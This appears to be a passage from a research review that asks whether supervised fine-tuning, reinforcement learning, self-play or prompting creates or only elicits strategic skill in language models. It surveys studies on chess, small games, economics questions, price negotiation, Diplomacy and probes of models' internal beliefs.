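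The models in the table had similar scores after SFT but very different scores after RL. The models in the first four rows received the same amount of RL, so the SFT data must account for most of the difference between them. Training on bare moves had apparently taught the model things that its written answers didn't yet show. An evaluator who tested the five models between SFT and RL would have missed this, because all of them were only slightly better than guessing.

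Dionisopoulos and colleagues looked for measurements after SFT that could predict the result after RL, and found three: the average score on all the chess tests, the share of moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal, and another language model's rating of the reasoning. The evidence comes from about a dozen runs with one starting model. The three largest runs had twice as much RL and at least four times as much SFT as the others, which may explain part of the relationship.

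The best model was better at choosing moves than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model that was the strongest open reasoning model at chess in the researchers' trials. It gave a legal move 98% of the time, compared with 94% for gpt-oss-120b, and its legal moves ranked higher (0.83 against 0.66). It also chose the best of five moves slightly more often. But it was worse at picking the worst of five and at listing a piece's legal moves, and it found only 14.8% of checkmates in unusual positions, compared with 78.3% for gpt-oss-120b. It played poorly in full games against o3, perhaps because its training had emphasised positions from later in the game.

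When the model gave a move without a list to choose from, RL also raised the share of trivial moves, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling a rook, from 2% to 22%. These moves are usually legal, so they account for part of the rise in legal moves. The worst case was one of the smaller runs on Best Line data, where 64% of moves after RL were trivial.

### When the reasoning stops matching the move

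Models trained mainly on Best Move did very well after RL, but their written reasoning often had little to do with the moves they chose. In one answer, the model discussed moving its king to f2 and making its rooks more active, then played b2b3, which it hadn't mentioned.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that such a model has already settled on a move and writes the reasoning to justify it. Best Move trains it to answer immediately, and RL rewards only the final answer, so neither stage requires the reasoning to lead to the move. In the larger run on this data, another model's rating of the reasoning fell from 5.0 to 2.2 out of 10 during RL. The rating combines how well the reasoning matches the answer with how effective and efficient the reasoning is.

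In the equally large run on Best Line data, the rating rose from 4.9 to 5.1, and the reasoning continued to match the moves. The model played slightly worse, however, with a move rank of 0.75 compared with 0.82. Training on sequences of moves may teach the model what happens next, which gives it something relevant to write. But such training doesn't guarantee better reasoning, since the rating fell from 4.7 to 3.1 in the smaller run on the same kind of data.

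So better play after RL is not good evidence that a model has learned to reason about strategy. During RL, models trained on Best Move may mainly have learned to use the move predictions they already had from SFT.

### From positions to whole games

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) built a platform on which language models play full games against each other, and used it to measure the playing strength of a version of Qwen3-8B at each stage of training. The first round of SFT used conversations about chess, and the second used other models' play on the platform, filtered by the quality of the final moves. GRPO followed, with rewards based on Stockfish's analysis.

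When given a list of legal moves, the model's rating rose from 1335 to 1612 after SFT and to 1776 after RL. These ratings apply only within ChessArena, where a player that picks legal moves at random is rated 1524. The original model was therefore worse than random play, mainly because such models often fail to give a usable move. Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs, is rated 2220 in ChessArena but only about 1600 on Lichess, so a model rated 1776 in ChessArena is well below average amateur strength.

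SFT appears to have done more than RL to teach the model to make legal moves, while RL did more to improve its choice among them. Without the list of legal moves, the share of moves that were legal rose from 9.8% to 66.3% after SFT and to 87.6% after RL. With the list, the share of moves among Stockfish's top three rose from 13.4% to 23.4% and then to 40.2%. But RL barely improved the model's accuracy at naming all the legal moves of a given piece. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model plays poorly without the list and may still rely on memorisation.

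ChessLLM, another 2025 model, is a version of the general model OpenLLaMA-3B fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens of complete games, more than 150 times as much data as in the largest SFT run by Dionisopoulos and colleagues. Its developers reported a rating of 1788 without any search program and legal moves 99% of the time. When Ethan Tang tested the original OpenLLaMA-3B on checkmate puzzles, it gave a legal move in only 5.5% of positions.

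The rating is less certain. Ethan Tang recalculated it from the match results and got 1530. The model played only the three weakest settings of Stockfish and was allowed up to ten attempts at each move. Its developers released neither the model nor the data. Hwang and colleagues add that such narrow training can damage a model's ordinary language, so that it produces fragments of chess notation. Even so, a language model can become very strong at chess with enough chess data. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports an estimated rating of 2630 for a Llama model trained on chess.

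QUEEN, a newer system, gets its chess knowledge from a specialist network. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected SmolLM3-3B, a general model, to a strong chess network so that the model could use the network's internal representation of the board. They trained the connection with questions about positions, then taught the combined model to explain its moves.

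Over seven further rounds, QUEEN analysed the positions that followed its most promising moves, and the researchers filtered the combined explanations with Stockfish and trained QUEEN on them. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the Lichess median for grandmasters. QUEEN depended on the specialist network. When the researchers replaced the network with a written description of the board in an early version, the rating fell from 1782 to 514, the same as C1-4B's. Skipping the questions about positions had the same effect.

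### How well frontier models play

The strongest general models now play far better than the small models in these RL experiments. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues estimated ratings of 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Lichess scale. Each played 32 games against chess programs of varying strength. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had an estimated rating of 1822.

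This puts the best of them well above the average Lichess player but far below the median grandmaster, who is rated 2730. Under the usual Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 5% of the points against such a grandmaster. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move avoided a serious mistake 82.5% of the time, and its whole predicted line avoided one 66.9% of the time. Newer models may well be stronger.

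Progress has been fast. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), o3 was the only model tested that played better than the average chess.com user, whose rating is about 611. Ratings from the two websites aren't directly comparable, but a rise from below the average player to above 2000 is too large to be explained by different rating scales alone.

Frontier models also differ greatly in chess skill. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 11 leading models played 40 games against each opponent, without a list of legal moves. On a scale that sets the weakest model to 0, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1325, o3 1009, GPT-5.2 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 236. The ranking hardly changed when games began from 20 different openings, so the leaders weren't just relying on a favourite opening. Most of the differences appeared after the opening, when the weaker models also attempted more illegal moves.

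Gemini 3 Flash scored 1297, nearly the same as Gemini 3 Pro. But in Tang and colleagues' puzzle test, Flash found the first move in 40.8% of puzzles and Pro in 75.4%. The two studies may have used different settings, but the contrast is another reason not to treat puzzle accuracy as a measure of playing strength.

None of these results shows which stage of training made frontier models good at chess, because the models' developers don't publish enough about the data. Dionisopoulos and colleagues note that an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, had an estimated rating of around 1700 and predicted the next move without written reasoning. That skill most likely came from game records in pretraining. If so, not all language models share the shortage of chess knowledge that Hwang and colleagues found in small open models.

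### Which stage supplied the ability

Three of the studies measured the same model before SFT, after SFT and after RL:

| Training | Measure | Before SFT | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Correct first moves in puzzles | Near 0% | 40.9% | 48.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | ChessArena rating | 1335 | 1612 | 1776 |
| Dionisopoulos and colleagues, largest run | Best of five moves | 19% | 31% | 62% |

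SFT produced most of the improvement in C1-4B and ChessArena's model, and all of it in ChessLLM. QUEEN's improvement came from both SFT and a separately trained chess network. Hwang and colleagues' models improved mainly through RL with graded scores from a chess network, but they plateaued at a low level.

The largest run by Dionisopoulos and colleagues is harder to classify. RL produced most of the measured gain, but the size of its contribution depended on the SFT data. The best explanation is that SFT supplied much of the chess knowledge and RL taught the model to use it in its answers. A run with the same RL and no chess SFT would have tested this, but the researchers did not try one because they judged the starting model too weak.

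SFT on moves chosen by Stockfish comes close to creating a capability, because the starting models rarely made a legal move unaided and the new information came from Stockfish. The role of RL is less clear. None of these studies gave the SFT model hundreds of attempts to see whether it could already match the RL model's best play. Such a test would need long puzzles or whole games, because repeated guessing soon finds the best move in a single position.

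## Training on self-play, economics problems and negotiation

The chess experiments trained and tested models on the same game. General strategic ability should also help in games a model has never practised, since predicting an opponent and finding a best response matter in all of them. Researchers have tested for this transfer after training models on games against copies of themselves, written economics problems and price negotiation. The gains are often large, but most of these studies gave the starting model only a few attempts, so they can't rule out that training elicited an ability it already had.

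### How two copies of a model train each other

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three small two-player games. These were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker in which each player holds one of three cards) and Simple Negotiation, in which players trade goods they value differently and whoever gains more value wins. Most of the analysis concerns the base model Qwen3-4B-Base.

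One model plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which player it is on each turn. The model reads the position, writes out its reasoning and gives a move. The game program then updates the position and passes the turn to the other side. Rewards are given only when the game ends. The winning side gets +1 and the losing side −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Every response a side wrote during the game receives that side's reward, whether or not it helped.

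Some positions are better than others from the start. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, for example, so a win from that side is less impressive. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of results for each role in each game:

advantage = result − running average for that game and role

The adjustment subtracts each player's average score from its result, where a win scores +1 and a loss −1. If the first player averages +0.3, its wins count as +0.7 and its losses as −1.3. The second player averages −0.3, so its wins count as +1.3 and its losses as −0.7. Without this adjustment, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

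Training included no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the limit in the reweighting formula did not apply. What the model could learn depended on what the two copies happened to try.

### Why a fixed opponent taught less

In self-play the opponent improves along with the model, so the training target keeps changing but the games stay close. To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues trained other copies of the model against fixed opponents. The copy trained against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite won no games against it at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. Its scores on reasoning tests rose at first but levelled off below those from self-play. Training against an opponent that moved at random collapsed.

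A model that loses every game has almost nothing to learn from because its results never vary, while one that usually wins can keep repeating whatever beats that one opponent. In self-play, by contrast, the model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier.

Liu and colleagues treat the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the model was exploiting a weakness in its opponent, but a model that was improving would also win more often. Likewise, a model that wins about half its games against a recent copy of itself may have stopped improving. The better evidence for self-play is that the model trained this way scored higher than the one trained against Gemini on reasoning tests, which neither was trained on.

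### What carried over to mathematics and new games

After 400 training steps on the three games, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 9.6% to 19.7%. SFT on 25,000 winning games played by the larger Qwen3-32B raised the average only to 39.7%.

Liu and colleagues argue that the model learned habits of reasoning in the games and then used them in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label samples of the model's work. Late in training, the model split a problem into cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions.

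However, the gain depended heavily on the starting model. Three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 and a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gained 1.4. The model trained on R1's reasoning had less room to improve, but Llama started at just 23.9%, so limited room doesn't explain its small gain. This suggests that the games mostly brought out careful step-by-step work, which ordinary post-training also brings out.

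The results in games point the same way. The table gives win rates against Gemini-2.0-Flash.

| Game | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | After self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe (practised) | 17.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Kuhn poker (practised) | 21.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Simple Negotiation (practised) | 15.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| Snake (new) | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Pig Dice (new) | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
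| Truth and Deception (new) | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Self-play clearly helped in games that the model had not practised. But an ordinary instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6% across the six games, nearly matching the game-trained model's 59.5%. The base model also did worse than random play in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, where random moves won 24.5% and 31.3% of games, so much of its weakness probably came from failing to give usable moves.

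Models trained on only one of the three games did about equally well against Gemini in the new games, whichever game they had trained on. They won 26–28% of games of Snake, 98–99% of Pig Dice and 80–83% of Truth and Deception. They differed more when they played each other, and the poker-trained model won 91.7% of its Pig Dice games. Still, the results against Gemini look more like a general improvement in following rules and thinking before moving than different strategic skills learned from each game.

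None of this rules out elicitation. The reported scores are for single attempts or averages over 32 attempts, and neither shows whether the base model could succeed at least once in hundreds of attempts. The most useful missing control is RL on puzzles with no opponent, in the same format and for the same number of steps. If that produced similar gains in the new games, the gains could not be credited to the strategic part of the training.

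### Self-play under repeated sampling

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, did give models many attempts, but they studied a different kind of self-play, in which the model does not have to predict or outwit an opponent. In Absolute Zero Reasoner, a single model invents programming problems and then solves them. Software runs the code to check the answers, and training rewards the model for both good problems and correct solutions.

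They compared two trained models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, to their Qwen2.5-Coder starting models on programming tests and the AIME. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem and the starting models did better with many, the same crossover that Yue and colleagues found for ordinary RL. However, the starting models' lead with many attempts was not statistically significant, so self-play may not have narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. It made them more reliable, but there was no sign that it extended that range.

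Chae and colleagues also argue formally that self-play can't reach solutions to which the base model gives zero probability, but softmax gives every solution a nonzero probability. The invented problems became harder during training. Intermediate problems had helped RL reach new solutions in the experiments on artificial tasks, but here they did not raise the scores at large k.

The finding applies to two coding models and one training system. It is a reason to expect the same crossover in SPIRAL's models on mathematics, but it doesn't show whether self-play creates skill against opponents.

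### More games, and a control without games

Models soon stop learning much from self-play on three simple games. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*GAMESMITH*, 2026) ran self-play on SPIRAL's games, and one model's share of draws rose from 7% to 25%. A draw gives little information about which moves were good, so they had GPT-5 invent 26 more games. In one, both players place the same mark and whoever completes a line loses. In another, the hand with the higher median card wins.

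GPT-5 wrote only the rules of each game, inside a fixed program that handled rewards and hidden information. A second model then wrote a version from the same description, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different outcomes. The collection grew to 336 variants through changes to rules, board sizes and notation.

Training began with SFT on games that Qwen3-32B played against itself, including its written reasoning, followed by self-play. There were so many variants that the model played each one too rarely for a separate running average of results to be reliable. Li and colleagues instead estimated the expected result from other plays of the same game in the current batch and from a prediction based on the game's rules and size, fitted to earlier results. With five plays of a game, the estimate for each play gave equal weight to the average of the other four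 and to the prediction.

They tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 reasoning benchmarks, none of which were games:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| SFT on the generated and original games, with the reasoning removed | 28.8% |
| SFT on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% |
| SFT on reasoning problems that were not games | 60.8% |
| SFT on the generated and original games | 62.5% |
| The same SFT, then self-play | 64.9% |

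The fourth row is the control that SPIRAL lacked. Qwen3-32B solved ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics, and the small model learned from the correct solutions. It gained 15.3 points, compared with 17.0 from SFT on games, so most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model's reasoning. Games added 1.7 points for this model, but Mistral-Nemo-Instruct scored 5.8 points higher after training on the ordinary problems than on games. The score in the second row is low because the model learned to answer immediately, which works badly in mathematics.

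Self-play then added 2.4 points, but only 0.2 when it used SPIRAL's method of estimating advantages. All these scores are averages of four attempts per question, which is far too few to rule out elicitation.

Li and colleagues also tested playing strength on 54 variants left out of training. Against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size, their model won 39.7% of best-of-three series after SFT and 42.5% after self-play, but it still lost more often than it won. The variants came from game families the model had practised, so they were an easier test of transfer than entirely new games. The comparison omits the base model, so we can't tell how much strategic skill the whole process added.

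### Learning strategy from economics problems

A model might also learn strategy from a textbook, without playing anyone. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Like an Economist* with Recon, a 7-billion-parameter model. They started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, rather than from a base model.

The 1,800 training questions covered 15 topics, including repeated games, equilibria and common biases in decision-making. A larger model, QwQ-32B, answered 868 of them correctly. The smaller model was trained on these worked answers with SFT, then on the full set with GRPO, an RL method. On 300 new questions, its reported score rose from 48.3% to 59.7% after SFT and 63.0% after RL, a total gain of 14.7 points. However, the paper also reports 186 correct answers after RL, which would be 62.0%. By that count, RL added only seven correct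 answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Each version of the model played itself 20 times in each of ten simple games that were not in the training set. The share of plays that ended in a Nash equilibrium rose from 59% to 63% after SFT and 69% after RL. Two games, Wait-Go and Hot-Cold, account for about three-quarters of the total rise. Equilibrium outcomes rose from 5 to 13 out of 20 in Wait-Go and from 13 to 19 in Hot-Cold, but fell from 13 to 10 in Trigame.

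Against GPT-4o-mini, in a different set of ten games, the average win rate rose from 49% to 56%. Each game was played ten times, so this increase could also be due to chance. In Nim, where players take turns removing objects from piles, the model lost all ten matches both before and after training, although Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct won seven.

### Did training add a pull towards equilibrium?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that training gave the model a transferable "equilibrium prior", a tendency to look for choices that are best responses to each other. They suggest that RL rewards a model for planning backwards from the outcome, and that this habit carries over to games. They attribute the failure in Nim to the game's reliance on a mathematical trick rather than incentives. The winning strategy is to leave piles whose sizes, written in binary, have an even number of 1s in each column, such as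 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11).

This explanation is not convincing, because the winning strategy in Nim is also an equilibrium strategy. Small positions can be solved by working backwards from the end, which is the habit that training is supposed to have taught. The model may also have lost all twenty games for a more mundane reason, such as misreading the rules or giving moves in the wrong format. Either way, the tendency does not extend to every game with an equilibrium.

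A narrower claim is more plausible. The training questions included game theory, so the model may have become better at recognising standard games and recalling how to solve them. That would help in small games with clearly stated payoffs.

The results also look more like elicitation than creation. In all ten self-play games, the starting model already reached an equilibrium in at least two of 20 plays. Equilibria were easy to reach because these games have few possible moves. Training made them more common on average.

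Reaching equilibrium more often doesn't necessarily mean playing better. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both earn less than if they had cooperated. Recon reached this equilibrium of mutual betrayal in all 20 plays, up from 19. A model could become more inclined to choose such outcomes without getting better at predicting other players. Testing it against opponents who make predictable mistakes would help distinguish these two changes, as it does in the guessing contest. The evaluation also lacks a control model given the same amount of post-training on problems unrelated to economics, and a test in which the starting model is simply prompted to find an equilibrium.

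### Learning to haggle

Bargaining gives a more direct measure of success, because a lower price is a better deal for the buyer. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct to buy products from a frozen copy of the same model. The products and prices came from Amazon listings, with 802 items for training and 128 for testing.

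The buyer knows its own budget but not the seller's cost, and it has six rounds to agree on a price. In each round it writes private reasoning, a message to the seller and a formal offer. Software stops the seller from accepting less than its cost, so the buyer can't profit from that mistake. If the two sides make a deal, the buyer's reward is

(budget − price) ÷ |budget − seller's cost|

One test item was a cologne that cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer's budget was $56. Buying it for $30 earns a reward of (56 − 30) ÷ (56 − 23.24), or about 0.79, while paying the full $56 earns 0. Walking away also earns 0, which is the best possible reward when the seller's cost exceeds the budget. An offer above the budget or a reply in the wrong format ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

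GRPO compared eight negotiations over each product. The buyer's tactics changed in four stages over 60 rounds of training:

- **Rounds 0–12.** The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. It quickly learned to open much lower.
- **Rounds 12–20.** Its opening offers became so low that many sellers refused to deal. Negotiations dragged on and often failed.
- **Rounds 20–30.** It raised its opening offers slightly, and the share of successful deals recovered.
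- **Rounds 30–60.** Its opening offers fell again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal. The conversations also became longer.

The untrained buyer offered $50 for the cologne and then its entire $56 budget. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, and bluffed that it could go no higher, although it had another $26 to spend. The seller accepted the $30 offer.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to better persuasion. As evidence, they note that deals held steady while offers fell and conversations grew longer, and they give examples of the dialogue. But the buyer may have learned only how slowly to raise its price. Replacing its messages with neutral ones while keeping its offers the same would show whether the messages made a difference.

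### Stronger and unfamiliar sellers

The trained buyer also did well against sellers it had not trained against, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and versions of the seller instructed to beg, to insult or to refuse almost everything. The table gives average rewards, with GPT-5.4 on its high-reasoning setting.

| Seller | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seller, new products | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
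| GPT-5.4 | −0.27 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Begging | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | −0.16 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | −0.37 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The trained buyer's reward fell by almost half when it faced GPT-5.4, probably because GPT-5.4 is a tougher seller, since GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer fell by a similar proportion. The trained buyer's figure may be too high. The paper reports 0.408 as both its average reward and its average share of the available savings on completed deals, but a quarter of its negotiations ended without a deal. If 0.408 describes only the completed deals, the average reward would be about 0.31, still well above GPT-5.4's.

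This is good evidence that RL produced a bargaining skill that works on unfamiliar opponents. It is much less clear whether RL created that skill. The starting model had already been through instruction tuning, which may have made it too agreeable, and the researchers tested it with only four negotiations per product. Its prompt did include an instruction to get the lowest price it could, so a missing instruction doesn't explain how it bargained before RL. But any language model can write "$10", and the buyer learned to open low within 12 rounds of training, which suggests that this tactic was easy to reach.

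A fair comparison would tell the untrained model to open very low and concede slowly, or give it a simple rule for setting its offers. If it then performed nearly as well as the trained model, RL would mainly have changed which tactics the model chose. All the tests involved haggling over the same kind of product, so they don't show whether the skill helps in auctions, alliances or other strategic settings.

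### Copying a strategy from a search program

Post-training can also give a model a strategy that another system has computed. The clearest example comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players give their orders at the same time, so each has to anticipate the other six.

In 2022, Cicero reached human-level play in the version of Diplomacy where players negotiate in ordinary language. It combined a language model with a separate planning algorithm, so its strategic ability did not come from the language model alone. According to *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), Cicero had 2.7 billion parameters and used up to 448 GPUs to generate games for training.

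Xu and colleagues instead trained a language model on the results of such planning, using the version of Diplomacy without conversation. DipNet, a small network that imitates human players, first played games to generate positions. A search program then estimated the value of possible orders based on both their expected payoff and how likely DipNet was to choose them. This resembles the reweighting formula, but it started from DipNet's play rather than the language model's, so the target strategy came from outside the model being trained.

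A player with ten units and 26 possible orders for each can combine them in about 140 trillion ways. DipLLM therefore gives one order at a time, taking into account the orders it has already given. Fine-tuning taught it to reproduce the orders in the data, with more weight on those the search program valued highly.

DipLLM scored 23.0% against a mixed group of opponents, compared with 20.8% for Cicero, both without search during play. The score is based on the number of supply centres each player holds, and seven equal players would average 14.3%. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero.

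They also measured the effects of fine-tuning and of giving orders one at a time, using games against six copies of DipNet:

| Version of the language model | Score | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| All orders at once, no fine-tuning | 0.2% | 0% |
| All orders at once, fine-tuned | 0.8% | 0% |
| One order at a time, no fine-tuning | 9.9% | 6.7% |
| One order at a time, fine-tuned | 29.4% | 25.2% |

Neither change alone was enough. Pass@k is not very informative here, because a model that wins 6.7% of its games, as in the third row, has a 97% chance of winning at least one of 50 games. Average strength is a more meaningful measure, and fine-tuning roughly tripled it.

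The model could often produce the individual moves already. Before fine-tuning, it gave low but noticeable probabilities to the two opening moves that the search program favoured, and fine-tuning made them much more likely, so for those moves the change looks like elicitation. The ability to choose well across a whole game is more likely to have been created by fine-tuning, because the search program supplied values indicating which orders were worth making. Fine-tuning the same model on DipNet's moves, one order at a time but without the program's values, would show how much those values contributed.

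## Changing the prompt, sampling or software around a fixed model

Several of the training studies did not check whether the untrained model needed only a better prompt. In the haggling study, for example, nobody told the untrained model to open low and concede slowly. Experiments can test this directly by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing its prompt, the way its answers are sampled or the software around it (a scaffold). If the model then plays better, the gain must come from abilities it already had or from whatever the prompt or software supplied.

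### Telling elicitation from outside help

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) offers a rule for separating these two sources. A model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is not reasonable if it effectively provides the capability itself. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate like a professional, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. In the guessing contest, "work out what the others will choose" would be reasonable, but "the others will average about 37, so take two-thirds of that" would supply the strategy.

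Many prompts and scaffolds fall somewhere in between, and controls can show how much they contribute. Researchers can run the software without the language model to see how well it plays alone, or remove parts of the prompt or scaffold one at a time. They also need to match the amount of computation, because a scaffold that calls the model 40 times per game gives it more chances to find a good move. The thinking budget alone can make a difference, so GENSTRAT, a comparison of finished models in games, tests it separately.

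Experiments that change the prompt, sampling or software around a fixed model can show that the model has an ability, but they rarely show that it lacks one, because a better prompt might succeed where the tested one failed.

### Worked examples that carry over to new games

In an early test, *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) gave a version of Codex two worked examples before each new matrix game, a game whose payoffs fit in a small table. The examples showed how to average the opponent's payoffs for each of its actions, assume it would choose the action with the higher average, and pick the reply with the highest payoff against that action. For instance, if the opponent could get 6 or 2 from one action and 3 either way from another, the averages would be 4 and 3, so the player would expect the first action and choose the best reply to it.

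The test games included the prisoner's dilemma and six other well-known types, each with five sets of payoffs. The test also included 30 two-stage games. The table shows how often Codex chose the best response.

| Prompt | One-stage games | Two-stage games |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 10 of 35 | 9 of 30 |
| Rules and "Let's think step by step" | 17 of 35 | 11 of 30 |
| Two examples, answers only | 13 of 35 | 8 of 30 |
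| Two examples with full reasoning | 35 of 35 | 27 of 30 |
| The same, without the search steps | 23 of 35 | 15 of 30 |
| The same, without the explanations of value | 31 of 35 | 14 of 30 |

Guessing would get about half of the one-stage games right, so Codex did no better than chance without the worked reasoning, even when it was given solved examples. The full examples gave it a complete method, including an assumption about how the opponent chooses, and Codex already had the ability to apply that method to new payoffs.

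Codex could also adapt the method. In the examples, players always maximised their own payoffs. When told instead to help an opponent who was maximising its own payoff, Codex scored 35 of 35 with the examples and 1 of 35 without them. This result is hard to explain as copying a template and suggests that the prompt elicited some general reasoning as well as supplying a procedure.

Gandhi and colleagues found that the model's accuracy fell as they added actions and players to the games. It solved the larger games perfectly once they let it send parts of the search to fresh copies of itself and use a calculator for averages and maximums. The copies added no new knowledge, but the calculator did some of the arithmetic.

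The approach also worked in a negotiation over hats, books and balls, with seven examples from a human expert. Against 11 human participants, the model averaged 7.6 points, compared with 6.7 when the examples left out reasoning about what the other side valued and 4.8 when they contained no reasoning. Each participant played only three rounds against each version, so the exact differences are uncertain.

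### Adding a game solver

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a scaffold that provides much more than a method. It guides a language model through three games with hidden information: Leduc Hold'em (poker with six cards), Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. Before each decision, SAGE gives the model three kinds of help:

- **An equilibrium strategy.** A separate program computes an approximate Nash equilibrium in advance, and SAGE passes on its recommended odds for each action.
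- **An estimate of the opponent's style.** Software compares the opponent's past actions with profiles such as "bluffer" or "conservative".
- **Possible oversights.** The model reviews similar earlier games and suggests what its reasoning may have missed.

The researchers also ran the equilibrium program and the plain model separately, which makes it possible to distinguish some of the sources of performance. The table gives average payoffs per game against six styles of opponent.

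| Player | Leduc Hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| Model with equilibrium strategy | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| Model with opponent estimate | 0.93 | 0.20 | 2.05 |
| Equilibrium program alone | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.08 |
| SAGE | 1.14 | 0.49 | 2.74 |

The equilibrium program, which uses no language model, achieved more than half of SAGE's gain over the plain model in Liar's Dice and more than a third in Leduc. In Goofspiel, however, it scored below the plain model, and the opponent estimate helped most. An equilibrium strategy protects a player from exploitation but doesn't adapt to an opponent's mistakes, so a player who recognises them may score higher.

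SAGE beat the equilibrium program in all three games, so the language model was doing more than passing on the program's advice. But when Chen and colleagues based that advice on a less accurate equilibrium strategy in Leduc, SAGE's payoff fell from 1.14 to 0.83, close to the plain model's 0.78. The software's profiles also covered the test opponents' styles, which made those opponents easier to identify. In direct play at Leduc, SAGE lost an average of almost three chips per game to a version of the model with only the equilibrium strategy.

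In a repeat of the comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, SAGE beat the plain model at every size in all three games. Its advantage seemed to grow with size in Leduc, where larger models may have used the extra help better, and followed no clear trend in the other two games. These results can't show how much strategic skill the models had by themselves, because SAGE supplied the same outside calculations at every size.

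### Information about opponents that models fail to use

A prompt can elicit better play only if the model has useful information to draw on. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for such information inside Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated matrix games, a three-player version of Kuhn poker with 20 cards, and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and must hide this from the others.

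Just before the model chose an action, the researchers recorded the numbers produced by one of its internal layers. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that weights and adds these numbers, to predict a fact the model couldn't see, such as an opponent's card or how often the opponent would choose each action. They call the probe's prediction the model's "internal belief". They also asked the model to state the same information in words. The probe was more accurate than the model's stated answer in four of the five tests. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they had to use a cruder kind of probe.

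A probe might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula on the raw record of the game. This formula did no better than chance at identifying the Nash equilibrium or the opponent's type. The probe did much better, so the model had already computed part of the answer. The formula did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's odds of choosing each action, since counting past actions gives a reasonable estimate.

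The models went wrong at two steps between observation and action. The first was forming beliefs. When an opponent was one of two types with different odds, the probe identified the type more than 75% of the time in the larger models. When the odds also depended on whether the round was red or blue, its accuracy fell below 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The models also updated their beliefs less and less in response to new evidence as a game went on.

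The second failure was in turning beliefs into actions. In the matrix games, the best response to the internal belief would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play about 95% of the time. Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on its internal belief would have closed almost all the rest. Part of the problem was a bias toward any action labelled "A", even when the researchers listed "B" first. Putting the internal belief into the prompt reduced this bias but didn't reliably raise payoffs.

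So the models held useful information that they failed to act on. In the payoff test, though, that information was little more than a count of the opponent's past actions, which the model could read in the prompt. The next step, using the count to compare the expected payoffs of two actions, was missing. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out a calculation.

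Written reasoning seems to help. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, gave more accurate beliefs in almost every test and mostly avoided the bias towards one letter. GPT-5.4 mini answered without written reasoning. It would have earned a higher payoff by acting on its own stated beliefs in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. These models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

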